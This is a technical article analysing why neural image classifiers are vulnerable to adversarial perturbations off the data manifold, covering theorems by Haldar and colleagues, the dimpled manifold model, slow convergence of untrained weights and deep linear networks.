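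An example with two training points shows how large the effect is. The positive point is at $(1, s)$ and the negative one is at $(-1, -s)$, where the first coordinate, $u$, is the signal and the second, $v$, is the shift. The max-margin linear classifier is $f = (u+sv)/(1+s^2)$. From the positive point, the boundary is $1+s^2$ away along the manifold and $(1+s^2)/s$ away in the off-manifold direction. For $s = 0.1$ these distances are 1.01 and 10.1, so a small shift gives the classifier only a weak off-manifold gradient.

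For their two-layer network, Haldar and colleagues prove that a converged network classifies typical test points correctly with probability at least $1-2e^{-d/16}$. With high probability, it also has adversarial perturbations in both kinds of direction, no longer than a constant times these bounds:

| Perturbation | L2 bound | L-infinity bound | As $\ell$ grows, with $\tau^2 = r/d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
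| Off-manifold | $\dfrac{r}{\rho\,\tau\sqrt{k\ell}}$ | $\dfrac{r\sqrt{2\log(2\ell)}}{\rho\,\tau\,\ell}$ | L2 falls to $\sqrt{r/k}/\rho$, L-infinity falls to 0 |
| On-manifold | $\dfrac1\rho\sqrt{\dfrac{r}{k(2+\tau^2)}}$ | $\dfrac{\sqrt r+\tau\sqrt{2\log(2r)}}{\rho\,(2+\tau^2)}$ | L2 rises slightly to $\sqrt{r/2k}/\rho$, L-infinity levels off near $\sqrt r/2\rho$ |

The effect of the dimension gap depends on the off-manifold length of the shifts, which is about $\tau\sqrt\ell$. The theorem's assumptions keep $\tau^2$ at the order of $r/d$ or below, which limits this length to about $\sqrt r$. With $\tau^2 = r/d$, the off-manifold L2 bound is $\sqrt{d/\ell}$ times its limiting value. The theorem about untrained weights has the same factor, so here too a larger gap soon makes almost no difference in L2. If $\tau$ stayed fixed instead, each added dimension would lengthen the shifts, and the bound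 would fall like $1/\sqrt\ell$.

The L2 bounds do not suggest that off-manifold attacks are shorter, either. With $\tau^2 = r/d$, the off-manifold bound is $\sqrt2$ times the on-manifold one. With $r = 100$ and shifts of length 1, it is about 14 times as large. Both are upper bounds, so the shortest off-manifold attack could still be shorter than the shortest on-manifold one.

The fall to zero in L-infinity is more striking, but much of it comes from spreading the same L2 length over more coordinates. In the simulation by Haldar and colleagues, the L-infinity strength of on-manifold attacks also approached zero, because the random map spread the signal over all the coordinates. When they multiplied the L-infinity strengths by $\sqrt d$, they roughly recovered the L2 trend.

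### The simulation

Haldar and colleagues drew 1,000 points with $r = 100$ and trained networks at increasing values of $d$, once with shifts of length about 10 and once with length about 1. The L2 attack strengths followed the predicted trends. In both cases, the on-manifold share of unrestricted attacks fell as $d$ rose, which they took as a sign of growing off-manifold vulnerability. They also found that image classifiers became easier to fool as the dimension gap grew.

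These simulations are far outside the conditions of the theorem. With two clusters, the assumption that limits the overlap between clusters can hold only if $r$ exceeds 2 million, and another assumption requires shifts longer than about 53. The agreement in trend is therefore evidence that the pattern extends beyond the conditions of the proof, but it doesn't confirm the mechanism.

Random off-manifold weights would also make the on-manifold share fall, because a random direction has 32% of its length in a 100-dimensional subspace when $d$ is 1,000 and 22% when $d$ is 2,000. Under the formula for converged weights, however, the off-manifold part of the gradient is about as long as the on-manifold part multiplied by the shift length and divided by $\sqrt r$. With shifts of length 1, the off-manifold part is a tenth as long as the on-manifold part, and an attack that follows the gradient has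 more than 99% of its length on the manifold at any $d$. A clear fall in that setting would need a cause other than the learned shifts, and weights left over from initialisation are the obvious candidate. Haldar and colleagues reject this explanation because such weights become negligible at convergence and because smaller initial weights or weight decay improved robustness only slightly.

In a second simulation they held $d$ at 2,000 and raised $r$, and the networks became more robust. This fits the theory but supports it only weakly. The cluster centres have length about $\sqrt r$, so they move farther apart as $r$ grows, which alone would make the classes harder to confuse.

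### Whether the shifts are part of the signal

The main objection to this theorem is that its off-manifold directions help to identify the label, because all the points in a cluster have the same shift and the same label. In the two-point example, $v$ is $s$ for the positive class and $-s$ for the negative class, so a classifier could use $v$ alone.

The same holds in the general case. The proof relies on the squared off-manifold length of each shift being more than $10k$ times its overlap with any other shift. Under this condition, projecting a typical test point onto

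$$u_\perp = \sum_q y_q\,(I-P)\zeta_q$$

and taking the sign gives the correct label without using the signal at all. The off-manifold attack in the theorem is a step along exactly this vector. It removes real evidence about the label and then replaces it with evidence for the other class.

Haldar and colleagues drew each cluster's shift without regard to its label. But when there are far more off-manifold dimensions than clusters, random shifts are nearly orthogonal, so some direction separates them by label, whatever the labels are. Test points come from the same clusters and have the same shifts, so that direction predicts their labels too. Giving every example its own random shift would avoid the problem, because those shifts could not predict a new point's label.

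The objection seems right, but it changes the meaning of the theorem more than it weakens it. If the shifts stand for something like lighting or background texture, a person would ignore them, and the attacked image would still look like the original class. The theorem then describes what Ilyas and colleagues called non-robust features in 2019, patterns that predict the label but that people don't notice. For their main evidence, they attacked every training image, relabelled it as the class the attack had aimed for, and trained a new network on these images alone. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) recounts that the new network still worked on ordinary test images. The perturbations must therefore have contained something useful for classifying ordinary images.

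Later work on the manifold view has moved closer to this explanation. *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparability* (2024) defines on-manifold and off-manifold directions by how much the data vary along them, regardless of how useful those directions are. A later version, *Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence*, argues that robustness can depend on learning subtle off-manifold features, and that gradient descent learns them slowly. On this account, the network is vulnerable because it learns too little in the off-manifold directions.

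Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* that a learned weakness can arise when a network represents more features than it has dimensions, because attacks can exploit the way those features are arranged. A weakness of this kind need not involve the data manifold.

### The dimpled manifold model

In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel propose that a network can learn the weakness even if the off-manifold directions are uninformative. They propose that during training the decision boundary first moves very close to the whole data manifold ("clinging"), then bends slightly to pass on the correct side of each group of examples ("dimpling"). In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective* (2016), Tanay and Griffin had already attributed the weakness to a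 boundary that lies close to the data, and they analysed the linear case mathematically.

Suppose the data lie on a horizontal sheet and the initial boundary passes well above a region containing both classes. One class is on the wrong side, so training pushes the boundary down at those points and does little at the points already classified correctly. Where the boundary starts below the sheet, training pushes it up, so most of the pushes are towards the data. Once the boundary is close, a steep vertical gradient lets shallow dimples separate neighbouring examples, which is easier than bending the boundary sharply. The steep gradient also means that a short vertical step changes the network's label.

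Shamir and colleagues observed both phases in a two-layer network with 4,000 neurons, trained on a line in two dimensions and on a plane in three. The plane was at height 0.5, so all the training inputs had the same vertical coordinate, which carried no information about the label. But because the plane did not pass through the origin, gradient descent could still change the vertical weights, which act like an extra bias. Training raises the output at positive points partly by increasing these weights in the neurons that raise the output. The output then increases with height around positive points, which puts the boundary below them, and the reverse happens around negative points.

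The objection about informative shifts does not apply to this example, but the example may not scale to higher dimensions. A flat data set that does not pass through the origin adds only one trainable perpendicular direction, however large $\ell$ is. That is the only perpendicular direction in three dimensions, but for flat data in 784 dimensions, gradient descent without weight decay would leave all the others untrained.

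The evidence from a large network is more relevant. Shamir and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a deep convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and tracked the average distance from test images to the boundary. The distance dropped quickly in the first few epochs (passes through the training data) and then fluctuated without falling further. If the weakness came only from the untrained weights, the distance should have increased as the outputs grew. But it was already small before training, as the theorems about random networks suggest.

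The model also gives a geometric explanation of the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues. Suppose the first network's boundary passes a distance $\epsilon$ below the cats and $\epsilon$ above the other class. The attack moves the cats down by $2\epsilon$ and the others up by $2\epsilon$, and each moved image gets the other class's label. A new network trained on these images has to put its boundary between the moved images and their original positions, which is about where the first boundary was, so it classifies the original images correctly. Shamir and colleagues regard this explanation as compatible with non-robust features, which they associate with the off-manifold directions.

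In this model, large regions above and below the manifold contain pseudo-images, which the network assigns to a class although they look nothing like members of that class. More recent measurements by Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) fit this part of the model. They found that the set of inputs a network confidently assigns to a class has orders of magnitude more dimensions than the corresponding human concept.

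Shamir and colleagues tested whether attacks are perpendicular to image manifolds by approximating the manifolds with autoencoders, an encoder-decoder approach also used by Stutz and colleagues. They split ordinary PGD perturbations into on-manifold and off-manifold parts, and also ran attacks restricted to each type of direction. Off-manifold attacks were only 1% to 3% longer than unrestricted ones, while on-manifold attacks were several times longer.

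| Data set | Assumed $r$ | Total length ÷ on-manifold length, random direction | Same ratio, PGD attack | On-manifold attack length ÷ unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 | 7.0 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| ImageNet | 3,584 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 5.7 |

These differences are close to what the dimensions alone would produce, since on-manifold attacks would be longer even if the gradient had no preferred direction. CIFAR-10 is the only dataset where the attacks favour off-manifold directions more than expected by chance, and on MNIST they favour them clearly less. Shamir and colleagues suggest that MNIST differs because a linear classifier already does well on it. So the measurements don't show that training made the networks especially sensitive off the manifold.

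Yannic Kilcher, who explains machine-learning papers on YouTube, disputed the model proposed in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* in a June 2021 video. He offered a "stretchy feature model" as an alternative and published code for a replication. The abstract of the version he discussed presented the paper's experiments as strong support for the claim that adversarial perturbations are roughly perpendicular to the manifold, but the comparison with random directions weakens that support.

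## Whether untrained weights matter after long training on imperfectly flat data

The leftover-weights explanation can still apply after long training, because training approaches its infinite limit very slowly. Two objections to the explanation are correct about that limit. First, the untrained component disappears from the max-margin formula for the weights. Second, real data vary at least slightly in nearly every direction, so gradient descent should leave almost nothing exactly at its initial value.

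### What convergence does to the untrained component

Haldar and colleagues object that, according to the max-margin formula, the orthogonal weights converge to zero on flat data, and that the fragility described by Melamed and colleagues comes from finite training and large initial weights. They concede that this fragility matters in practice, because training is always finite, but deny that it is the main reason for off-manifold attacks.

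But the theorem behind this argument describes only the direction of the weights, so it does not imply that the untrained component gets smaller. The earlier weight vector has a part (0.5, 0.5) parallel to the data line and a part (0.4, −0.4) perpendicular to it. If training enlarges the parallel part to (5, 5), the perpendicular part is 8% as long as the whole vector, and at (50, 50) it is 0.8% as long. The perpendicular part is still (0.4, −0.4) in both cases, so a step off the line changes this neuron's input by exactly as much as it did before training. The network becomes more robust only because its output is now larger, so a larger step is needed to overcome it.

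### How fast the outputs grow

With a fixed second layer, then, the perturbation needed is roughly proportional to the output. Consider a training point with a correctly signed output $q$, and suppose that the same neurons stay active. The output is then linear in the first-layer weights, and the logistic loss pulls on those weights with a strength proportional to $1/(1+e^q)$. This gives

$$\frac{dq}{dt} = \frac{c}{1+e^q} \approx c\,e^{-q}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q \approx \log(ct),$$

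where $c$ depends on the data and the step size. Each further increase of 1 in the output takes about 2.7 times as long as the one before.

Two theorems prove this rate under different conditions. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) considers networks whose output is multiplied by $s^L$ when all the trained weights are multiplied by $s$. A ReLU network with $L$ trained layers and no biases has this property. Once such a network classifies every training point correctly with a low enough loss, its weight norm grows like $(\log t)^{1/L}$, so its outputs grow like $\log t$. The loss must have an exponential tail, as the logistic loss does. For ReLU networks, the proof covers only gradient flow, because the version for finite steps requires a smooth network.

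Cai, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Two-Layer Networks*, allow finite steps of constant size. They train only the first layer, as in the theorem about untrained weights, but replace the ReLU with smooth functions that resemble it, such as a ReLU with a rounded corner. They prove that once the loss is below a threshold, it falls like $1/t$ and the weight norm grows like $\log t$. To guarantee that training reaches the threshold, they also assume that a linear classifier could separate the data and that the activation's slope never gets close to zero.

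With 1,000 training points, the average loss has to be below about 0.00007 to meet the threshold, but Haldar and colleagues stopped training some of their MNIST networks at a loss of 0.02. To apply the logarithmic rate to ordinary training, we therefore have to rely more on the simple calculation above than on the theorems.

Between a thousand and a million steps, $\log t$ only doubles, from 6.9 to 13.8. If the constant $c$ is 1, and the off-manifold gradient is the typical 0.69 from the MNIST example, the estimated distance to the boundary rises from 10 to 20. If $c$ is 0.01, the output rises from 2.3 to 9.2 and the distance from about 3 to 13. In either case, training a thousand times longer adds 6.9 to the output.

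A distance of 20 is not a small perturbation on MNIST, but it is on ImageNet, where an input with 150,528 coordinates of about 1 has a length of 388. The logarithmic rate also strengthens the argument that the margin stays below order $\log^2 d$, because reaching that bound on MNIST would take around $10^{19}$ steps if $c$ is 1.

The improvement is slower still if training also changes the second layer. The total weight norm then grows like $\sqrt{\log t}$, and under gradient flow the two layers grow together, so the off-manifold gradient grows at the same rate. The distance, which is the output divided by this gradient, therefore grows only like $\sqrt{\log t}$, or by a factor of 1.4 between a thousand and a million steps.

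### How far ordinary training is from convergence

In the MNIST example with 1,000 neurons, the untrained components have a combined length of about 31. If each unit of length added to the trained weights raises the smallest output by 1, the trained part becomes as long as the untrained part when that output reaches 31, which takes about $3\times10^{13}$ steps if $c$ is 1. Robustness improves well before that, because it depends on the size of the output and not on which part of the weights is longer. But a formula that omits the untrained part poorly describes any network that someone could train this way.

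In their simulation, for example, Haldar and colleagues trained networks of 2,000 neurons for 1,000 full-batch steps with a step size of 0.1. The networks reached perfect training accuracy, but the convergence argument is no reason to think that the initial weights had become negligible. Their comparison with smaller initial weights is more relevant evidence.

Lyu and Li measured how slow convergence is in convolutional networks trained on MNIST. They tracked the normalised margin (the margin divided by the $L$-th power of the weight norm), which should level off at convergence. With a constant step size, it was about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs and still rising. When they increased the step size as the loss fell, it reached about 0.0012 in the same number of epochs. The loss in that run fell below $10^{-800}$, which would take on the order of $10^{800}$ steps of constant size at the $1/t$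 rate.

Longer training also noticeably improved L2 robustness on both training and test images. This fits the prediction that larger outputs gradually outweigh the effect of the untrained weights. But Lyu and Li did not separate on-manifold from off-manifold attacks, so the result fits equally well with an improvement in the trained weights.

### Data with a little variance in every direction

MNIST contains both frozen directions, which have no variance, and thin ones, which have very little. A corner pixel that is black in every image is a frozen direction. According to calculations by He and colleagues, the variance along MNIST's widest direction is $5.26\times10^{16}$ times the variance along its thinnest, a ratio so large that the smaller variance could be rounding error. They then changed a trained network's first-layer weights along the thinnest direction. The output for an image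 of a 2 stayed the same until they also moved the image in that direction.

The case where off-manifold variance is small but not zero can be analysed with linear regression. Each of the $N$ training inputs has an on-manifold part of ordinary size and off-manifold noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The label depends only on the on-manifold part, so the ideal off-manifold weight is zero. The model minimises squared error, and with any noise at all, every weight has one best value.

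For the off-manifold weight, this best value is not zero, because in a finite sample the noise has a chance correlation with whatever part of the label the model cannot otherwise explain. This correlation is typically of order $1/\sqrt N$. The noise is only of size $\sigma$, so the model needs a weight $1/\sigma$ times larger to exploit it. The off-manifold weight therefore settles at a value of order

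$$\frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt N}.$$

The best off-manifold weight is larger when the data are thinner. With $\sigma = 0.01$, it takes about 10,000 examples to bring its size down to 1. The size also depends on the label. If the label is exactly linear in the on-manifold part, nothing is left for the off-manifold part to explain, so the best off-manifold weight is zero.

Gradient descent approaches this value slowly. Each step of size $\eta$ shrinks the gap between the weight and its final value by a factor of about $1-\eta\sigma^2$, so the time needed is of order $1/\sigma^2$. With $\sigma = 0.01$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the factor is 0.99999 and the gap halves in about 69,000 steps. If the final value is close to zero, the initial weight also takes about this long to halve. For an on-manifold weight whose input has variance 1, the gap halves in about seven steps. He and colleagues confirmed the $1/\sigma^2$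 scaling in simulations and also proved it for deep linear networks.

### Why stopping early can help or hurt

During training, the off-manifold weight is a mixture of its initial and final values,

$$w(t) = e^{-\eta\sigma^2t}\,w(0) + \left(1-e^{-\eta\sigma^2t}\right)w^*,$$

where $w^*$ is the final value. The table gives its typical size for $\sigma = 0.01$ and $\eta = 0.1$. The initial weight has the standard scale for MNIST, 0.036, and the unexplained part of the label has standard deviation 1.

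| Training examples | After 1,000 steps | After 100,000 steps | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.11 | 6.3 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 0.037 | 0.63 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.1 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.035 | 0.015 | 0.01 |

Continuing to train on up to a million examples makes the model more fragile off the manifold, because it replaces a small random weight with a larger one fitted to noise. The break-even point is $d/\sigma^2$, or about 7.8 million examples, and with a hundred million, continued training makes the model more robust. He and colleagues likewise suggest early stopping when $\sigma\sqrt N$ is small, and advise against it when $\sigma\sqrt N$ is large and the label is nearly linear.

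Variance in every direction does not necessarily remove the weakness. In a small data set, it can turn a weakness left over from initialisation into a larger, learned one. Here the off-manifold directions predict the label only in the training sample, whereas the learned weakness in the cluster theorem arises because they also predict it in new data.

More data help ReLU networks much less than linear models. When He and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks on noisy data, the squared change in output off the manifold fell roughly like $N^{-0.37}$, compared with $N^{-1}$ in the linear case. Halving the change in output takes four times as many examples in a linear model, but about 40 times as many at the rate they measured. The exponent was nearly the same with one off-manifold dimension as with ten. This rate is an empirical fit to small regression problems.

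### Which directions training reaches

A larger step size can shorten the wait only up to a point. In *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024) explain that, for logistic regression and two-layer linear networks, the direction with the most variance limits the step size because larger steps would overshoot there. Even at the largest safe step size, a thin direction takes longer than the direction with the most variance, by a factor equal to the ratio of their variances. In the regression example, the halving time is still about 6,900 steps at a step size of 1, which is half the largest stable value.

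Mini-batches may not help much either. He et al. suggest that mini-batches could reduce the convergence time to order $1/\sigma$, but the off-manifold weights also converged slowly in their test with batches of 50. In plain linear regression, random mini-batches leave the average path of the weights unchanged, so they cannot make the weights decay faster on average.

The logistic loss slows this decay further. Its curvature in each direction is the variance of the data multiplied by $p(1-p)$, averaged over examples, where $p$ is the predicted probability of one class. This factor is at most a quarter, so the halving time in the example rises from 69,000 steps to at least 277,000. At an output of 6.9 the factor is about a thousandth and the halving time is about 69 million steps, so training almost stops correcting weights in thin directions once the network classifies its training data confidently.

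At ordinary training lengths, the objection about convergence has little force, and the one about imperfectly flat data applies only in some directions. In $T$ steps of size $\eta$, squared-error training removes most of the initial weight only in directions where the standard deviation of the data is well above $1/\sqrt{\eta T}$. For 10,000 steps of size 0.1, this threshold is about 0.03 for pixels scaled from 0 to 1, and it is at least twice that for the logistic loss. Where the data varies less than this, the weights behave much as if they were frozen, although training on a small sample can still add a learned weight to the initial one. For ReLU networks, the threshold is an extrapolation from linear models.

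### Experiments with very long training

Haldar and colleagues tested whether image classifiers become more robust if training continues long after they have fitted the data. They trained convolutional networks for 1,000 epochs on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, and for 4,000 epochs on CIFAR-10. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the training loss was near zero after about 10 epochs and test accuracy hardly changed after that, but accuracy under L-infinity PGD attacks kept rising. On CIFAR-10, accuracy reached about 60% under attacks that could change each pixel by up to 8/255, whereas ordinary training usually gives 0%.

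The gains came faster with a second-order method, which takes larger steps in directions where the loss curves less. This fits the explanation that slow learning in thin directions causes part of the weakness. Networks with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers during training, did not improve. Haldar and colleagues attribute this to a different implicit bias: training tends towards equal margins for all points instead of the largest possible margin.

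The gains call for caution because the 60% on CIFAR-10 is higher than the 47% they quote for a network trained specifically to resist such attacks. After thousands of epochs, the loss gradient that PGD relies on can become so small that it rounds to zero, and the attack then fails even if the boundary is close. Attacking the network's raw outputs instead of the loss would help rule this out.

These experiments are also a poor test of the leftover-weights explanation because they used Adam, which can change weights that plain gradient descent leaves unchanged and does not slow down in the same way when the gradient shrinks. The logarithmic growth rate therefore may not apply, and a thousand epochs of Adam may bring a network much closer to convergence than as many epochs of gradient descent.

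## Whether the explanation extends to deeper fully connected networks

In a fully connected network of any depth, gradient descent still leaves the first layer's untrained component at its initial value, so that half of the two-layer explanation holds. The size of an off-manifold step's effect on the output is harder to determine, because training also changes the later layers, which can amplify or damp the effect.

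### The first layer at any depth

In deeper networks, as in the two-layer case, each update to a first-layer weight vector is a combination of training inputs. If $W_1$ is the matrix whose rows are the $w_i$, the gradient of the loss with respect to $W_1$ is a sum of terms $s_j\,x_j^{\mathsf T}$, one for each training input $x_j$, and the later layers, biases and activation functions affect only the vector $s_j$. He and colleagues state as a lemma that the untrained component does not change during training, for ReLU networks with any number of layers trained by full-batch or stochastic gradient descent.

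The lemma is limited to "pure" gradient descent, and it can fail with Adam. Suppose the data lie on a line through the origin in the direction (2, 1), so that every gradient for a weight vector is a multiple of (2, 1). Adam divides each coordinate of the step by a running estimate of that coordinate's size, so its first step is about equally long in both coordinates, say $(\eta, \eta)$. The part of this step perpendicular to the line is $(-0.2\eta, 0.4\eta)$, so Adam changes the component of the weights that gradient descent would leave untrained.

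The lemma still holds under Adam in some cases, such as when the subspace is aligned with the input axes. The weight for a pixel that is black in every image has a gradient of exactly zero, which Adam's rescaling leaves at zero. The lemma also holds on the line $y = x$, because both coordinates receive the same gradient at every step. With ordinary momentum, it holds on any subspace, since momentum only adds up past gradients.

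In the MNIST example by He and colleagues, extra weights along the thinnest direction of the data had no effect on an unaltered image, which shows that the training images do not constrain such weights. They added these weights by hand, so the example does not show how large such weights are after ordinary training.

### What the later layers do to it

Let $g(x_0)$ be the gradient of the network's output with respect to the inputs of the first-layer neurons, at a point $x_0$ on the data subspace. If $\hat W$ is the matrix of untrained components $\hat w_i$, the off-manifold gradient is

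$$(I-P)\nabla N(x_0) = \hat W^{\mathsf T} g(x_0).$$

This is a weighted sum of the random vectors $\hat w_i$. In the two-layer theorem the weights in the sum are $\pm1/\sqrt m$ for active neurons and zero for the rest. In a deeper network, training determines them. But $\hat W$ has no effect on any output on the subspace, so $g(x_0)$ is still independent of it, and the sum is still a normal random vector once $g(x_0)$ is given. Its length is typically

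$$\beta\sqrt{\ell}\;\|g(x_0)\|.$$

The two-layer bounds on the off-manifold gradient therefore hold at any depth, with $\|g(x_0)\|^2$ in place of the active fraction $a$. The deeper bounds are less informative, because $a$ is at most 1, whereas $\|g(x_0)\|$ can take any value.

A large $\|g(x_0)\|$ does not by itself bring the boundary closer, since the later layers also scale the output. In a network without biases, the output equals $g(x_0)\cdot h$, where $h$ is the vector of first-layer activations. Dividing the output by the typical off-manifold gradient gives an estimated distance of

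$$\frac{\|h\|\cos\theta}{\beta\sqrt\ell},$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $g(x_0)$ and $h$. Depth does not appear in the formula at all, except through its influence on $h$ and $\theta$.

Before training, the angle is close to 90 degrees and the estimate is about $\|x_0\|/\sqrt\ell$, which is nearly the distance that Daniely and Shacham found for random networks. Training can increase the estimate by enlarging the on-manifold part of the first layer or by turning the later layers so that they respond more to the activations that the data produce.

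### Bounds that multiply layer by layer

The gradient only describes short steps. For an off-manifold step $z$ of any length, the two-layer bound on the change in output, $\|\hat Wz\|$, has to be multiplied by the operator norm of each later layer, which is the largest factor by which that layer stretches any vector. In a network with $L$ layers of weights, this gives

$$|N(x_0+z)-N(x_0)| \le \|W_L\|\cdots\|W_2\|\,\|\hat Wz\|.$$

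He and colleagues prove a more detailed bound on the squared change, averaged over the data region. It multiplies the trained weights of the first two layers by the squared operator norms of all the others. For small $\beta$, its leading term is proportional to $\beta^2$. The bound allows the layers to have different widths. He and colleagues point out that a narrow later layer does not remove the off-manifold signal, because training on flat data does not lead the network to filter it out.

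Their bound, as printed, needs an extra factor of the first layer's width. It adds up the squared changes from individual neurons, which gives twice the squared change of one neuron when two are identical, but together they actually produce four times as much. The correction doesn't change how the bound depends on $\beta$ or on the later layers.

He and colleagues confirmed that dependence in experiments on a small regression problem with $r = 3$ and $\ell = 2$. They trained networks of several depths, with 100 neurons in each hidden layer, on 5,000 points. They gave every first-layer neuron the same off-manifold weights, then varied the size of these weights and the length of the off-manifold step. At each depth, the squared change in output grew with the square of each. Networks with one hidden layer followed a different curve from deeper ones, which they partly attribute to the product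 of operator norms.

In the experiments with noisy training data, extra examples helped deeper networks slightly more. The squared change in output fell like $N^{-0.37}$ with two layers, $N^{-0.40}$ with four and $N^{-0.43}$ with six. At these rates, halving the change in output would take about 40, 31 and 24 times as many examples, respectively, compared with four times as many for a linear model.

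The product of operator norms greatly overstates the effect of depth, at least before training. Under He initialisation (named after Kaiming He, not the He of this bound), the weights of a layer with $n$ inputs have standard deviation $\sqrt{2/n}$, which keeps a typical signal the same length from layer to layer. However, a square layer stretches some vectors by a factor of about 2.8, so the product of operator norms for nine such layers is about 11,600. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, proved that the worst-case sensitivity of a wide random network without biases grows only like the square root of the logarithm of its depth. Going from one hidden layer to ten raises that rate by a factor of 1.8. They leave trained ReLU networks to future work.

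### Deep linear networks

In a deep linear network, which has no activation functions, we can calculate what training does to the later layers. The network's output is $W_L\cdots W_1x = w\cdot x$, so it can represent only linear functions, but it learns them differently from ordinary linear regression. The end-to-end weight vector $w$ has an on-manifold part $w_\parallel$ and an off-manifold part $w_\perp$, and $w_\perp$ is the off-manifold gradient at every point. In linear regression on flat data, $w_\perp$ never changes. In a deep linear network, $w_\perp$ is the product of the later layers and the frozen $\hat W$, so it changes whenever the later layers do.

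He and colleagues analyse this under gradient flow, starting from balanced layers, which means that $W_{k+1}^{\mathsf T}W_{k+1} = W_kW_k^{\mathsf T}$ for every pair of neighbouring layers. If $G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $w_\parallel$, then

$$\frac{dw_\parallel}{dt} = -\|w\|^{-2/L}\left(\|w\|^2G+(L-1)(w_\parallel\cdot G)\,w_\parallel\right),$$

$$\frac{dw_\perp}{dt} = -(L-1)\,\|w\|^{-2/L}\,(w_\parallel\cdot G)\,w_\perp.$$

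With one layer, the right-hand side of the second equation is zero. With more layers, $w_\perp$ keeps its direction, and its length grows or shrinks according to the sign of $w_\parallel\cdot G$. If there is one on-manifold dimension and the best on-manifold weight is 1, $w_\perp$ shrinks when $w_\parallel$ starts above 1 and has to decrease, and grows when $w_\parallel$ starts between 0 and 1. In several dimensions, the region of $w_\parallel$ where $w_\perp$ grows is an ellipsoid whose surface passes through the origin and the target. If the data vary equally in all on-manifold directions, the ellipsoid is a sphere with those two points at opposite ends.

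For starting points on the far side of the target, He and colleagues prove an upper bound on the final weight, provided the path does not cross this ellipsoid on the way:

$$\|w_\perp\|^2 \le \|w_\perp(0)\|^2 - \frac{(L-1)\,\|w_\perp(0)\|^2}{L\|w_\parallel(0)\|^2+\|w_\perp(0)\|^2}\left(\|w_\parallel(0)\|^2-\|w_\parallel^*\|^2\right),$$

where $w_\parallel^*$ is the target. Take a target of 1 and a start at $w_\parallel = 2$, $w_\perp = 1$. With five layers the bound on the squared weight is $1 - \tfrac{4}{21}\times3 = 0.43$, so the off-manifold weight ends at 0.65 or less. With a hundred layers the limit is 0.51. Linear regression would leave the weight at 1.

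The two differential equations also give the exact end point. Together they imply that $\log\|w_\perp\|$ changes at $1-1/L$ times the rate of $\log\|w\|$, so the ratio

$$\frac{\|w_\perp\|}{\|w\|^{1-1/L}}$$

stays constant throughout training. This constant is the length of the frozen component. In a balanced network each layer has norm $\|w\|^{1/L}$, so the $L-1$ later layers together multiply the frozen component by $\|w\|^{1-1/L}$. Solving for the point where $w_\parallel = 1$ gives the final off-manifold weight for any start:

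| Layers | Start (2, 1) | Start (0.5, 1) | Start (0.01, 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.17 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 1.43 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 1.94 | 0.92 |

Depth helps in the first case and hurts in the other two. In the limit of infinite depth, training rescales $w$ without changing its direction, so a network that starts with equal weights on and off the manifold also ends with equal weights.

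If $w_\parallel$ starts with the wrong sign, training reaches the same end point by a longer route. From (−2, 1), a five-layer network first shrinks towards the origin. Its off-manifold weight falls to 0.04 by the time $w_\parallel$ passes zero, then grows back to 0.59 as the network learns the target. Stopping training halfway would give a much more robust network than the final one, but it would not have learned the task.

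The last column matters most for the proposed remedy of smaller initial weights. If both weights start at a small value $\varepsilon$, the constant ratio is $\varepsilon^{1/L}$ times a factor between 0.7 and 1, and the final off-manifold weight is within about 30% of $\varepsilon^{1/L}$. With five layers and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, each layer starts with a norm of about 0.43. Dividing every layer by 3 reduces the product of the layers by a factor of 243, but the final off-manifold weight only falls from 0.31 to 0.10, about a factor of 3. Training enlarges the later layers again until they fit the data, so the only lasting benefit comes from the smaller first layer. (The smaller start also makes training slower.)

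None of this depends on the loss, so it also applies to classification. Under the logistic loss $\|w\|$ keeps growing, and the distance to the boundary in off-manifold directions, which is the output divided by $\|w_\perp\|$, grows like $\|w\|^{1/L}$. Between a thousand and a million steps the output roughly doubles. The distance also doubles with one layer, but grows by a factor of only 1.4 with two layers and 1.15 with five. Long training therefore improves off-manifold robustness less in a deeper network. For ReLU networks this is an extrapolation, although the norms of their layers also grow together under gradient flow.

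Ordinary random initialisation does not produce balanced layers, so the exact figures will differ in practice, but the freezing does not depend on the layers being balanced. *Solving Inverse Problems with Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) shows that each step of ordinary gradient descent with weight decay multiplies the off-subspace part of the first layer by the same factor, regardless of the later layers.

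### A five-layer experiment

Melamed and colleagues trained every layer of a five-layer ReLU network on their seven points on the line $y = x$ until the margin reached 0.3. Each hidden layer had 100 neurons, and all layers had biases. They trained the network once with PyTorch's default initial weights, once with the default weights divided by 3 in every layer, and once with the default weights and L2 regularisation of strength 0.01.

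With default settings, the decision boundary passed close to the data points in the off-manifold direction. In the other two runs it was almost perpendicular to the line, so only a very long step off the line would change the classification. Since all three networks had the same margin, the difference does not come from larger outputs.

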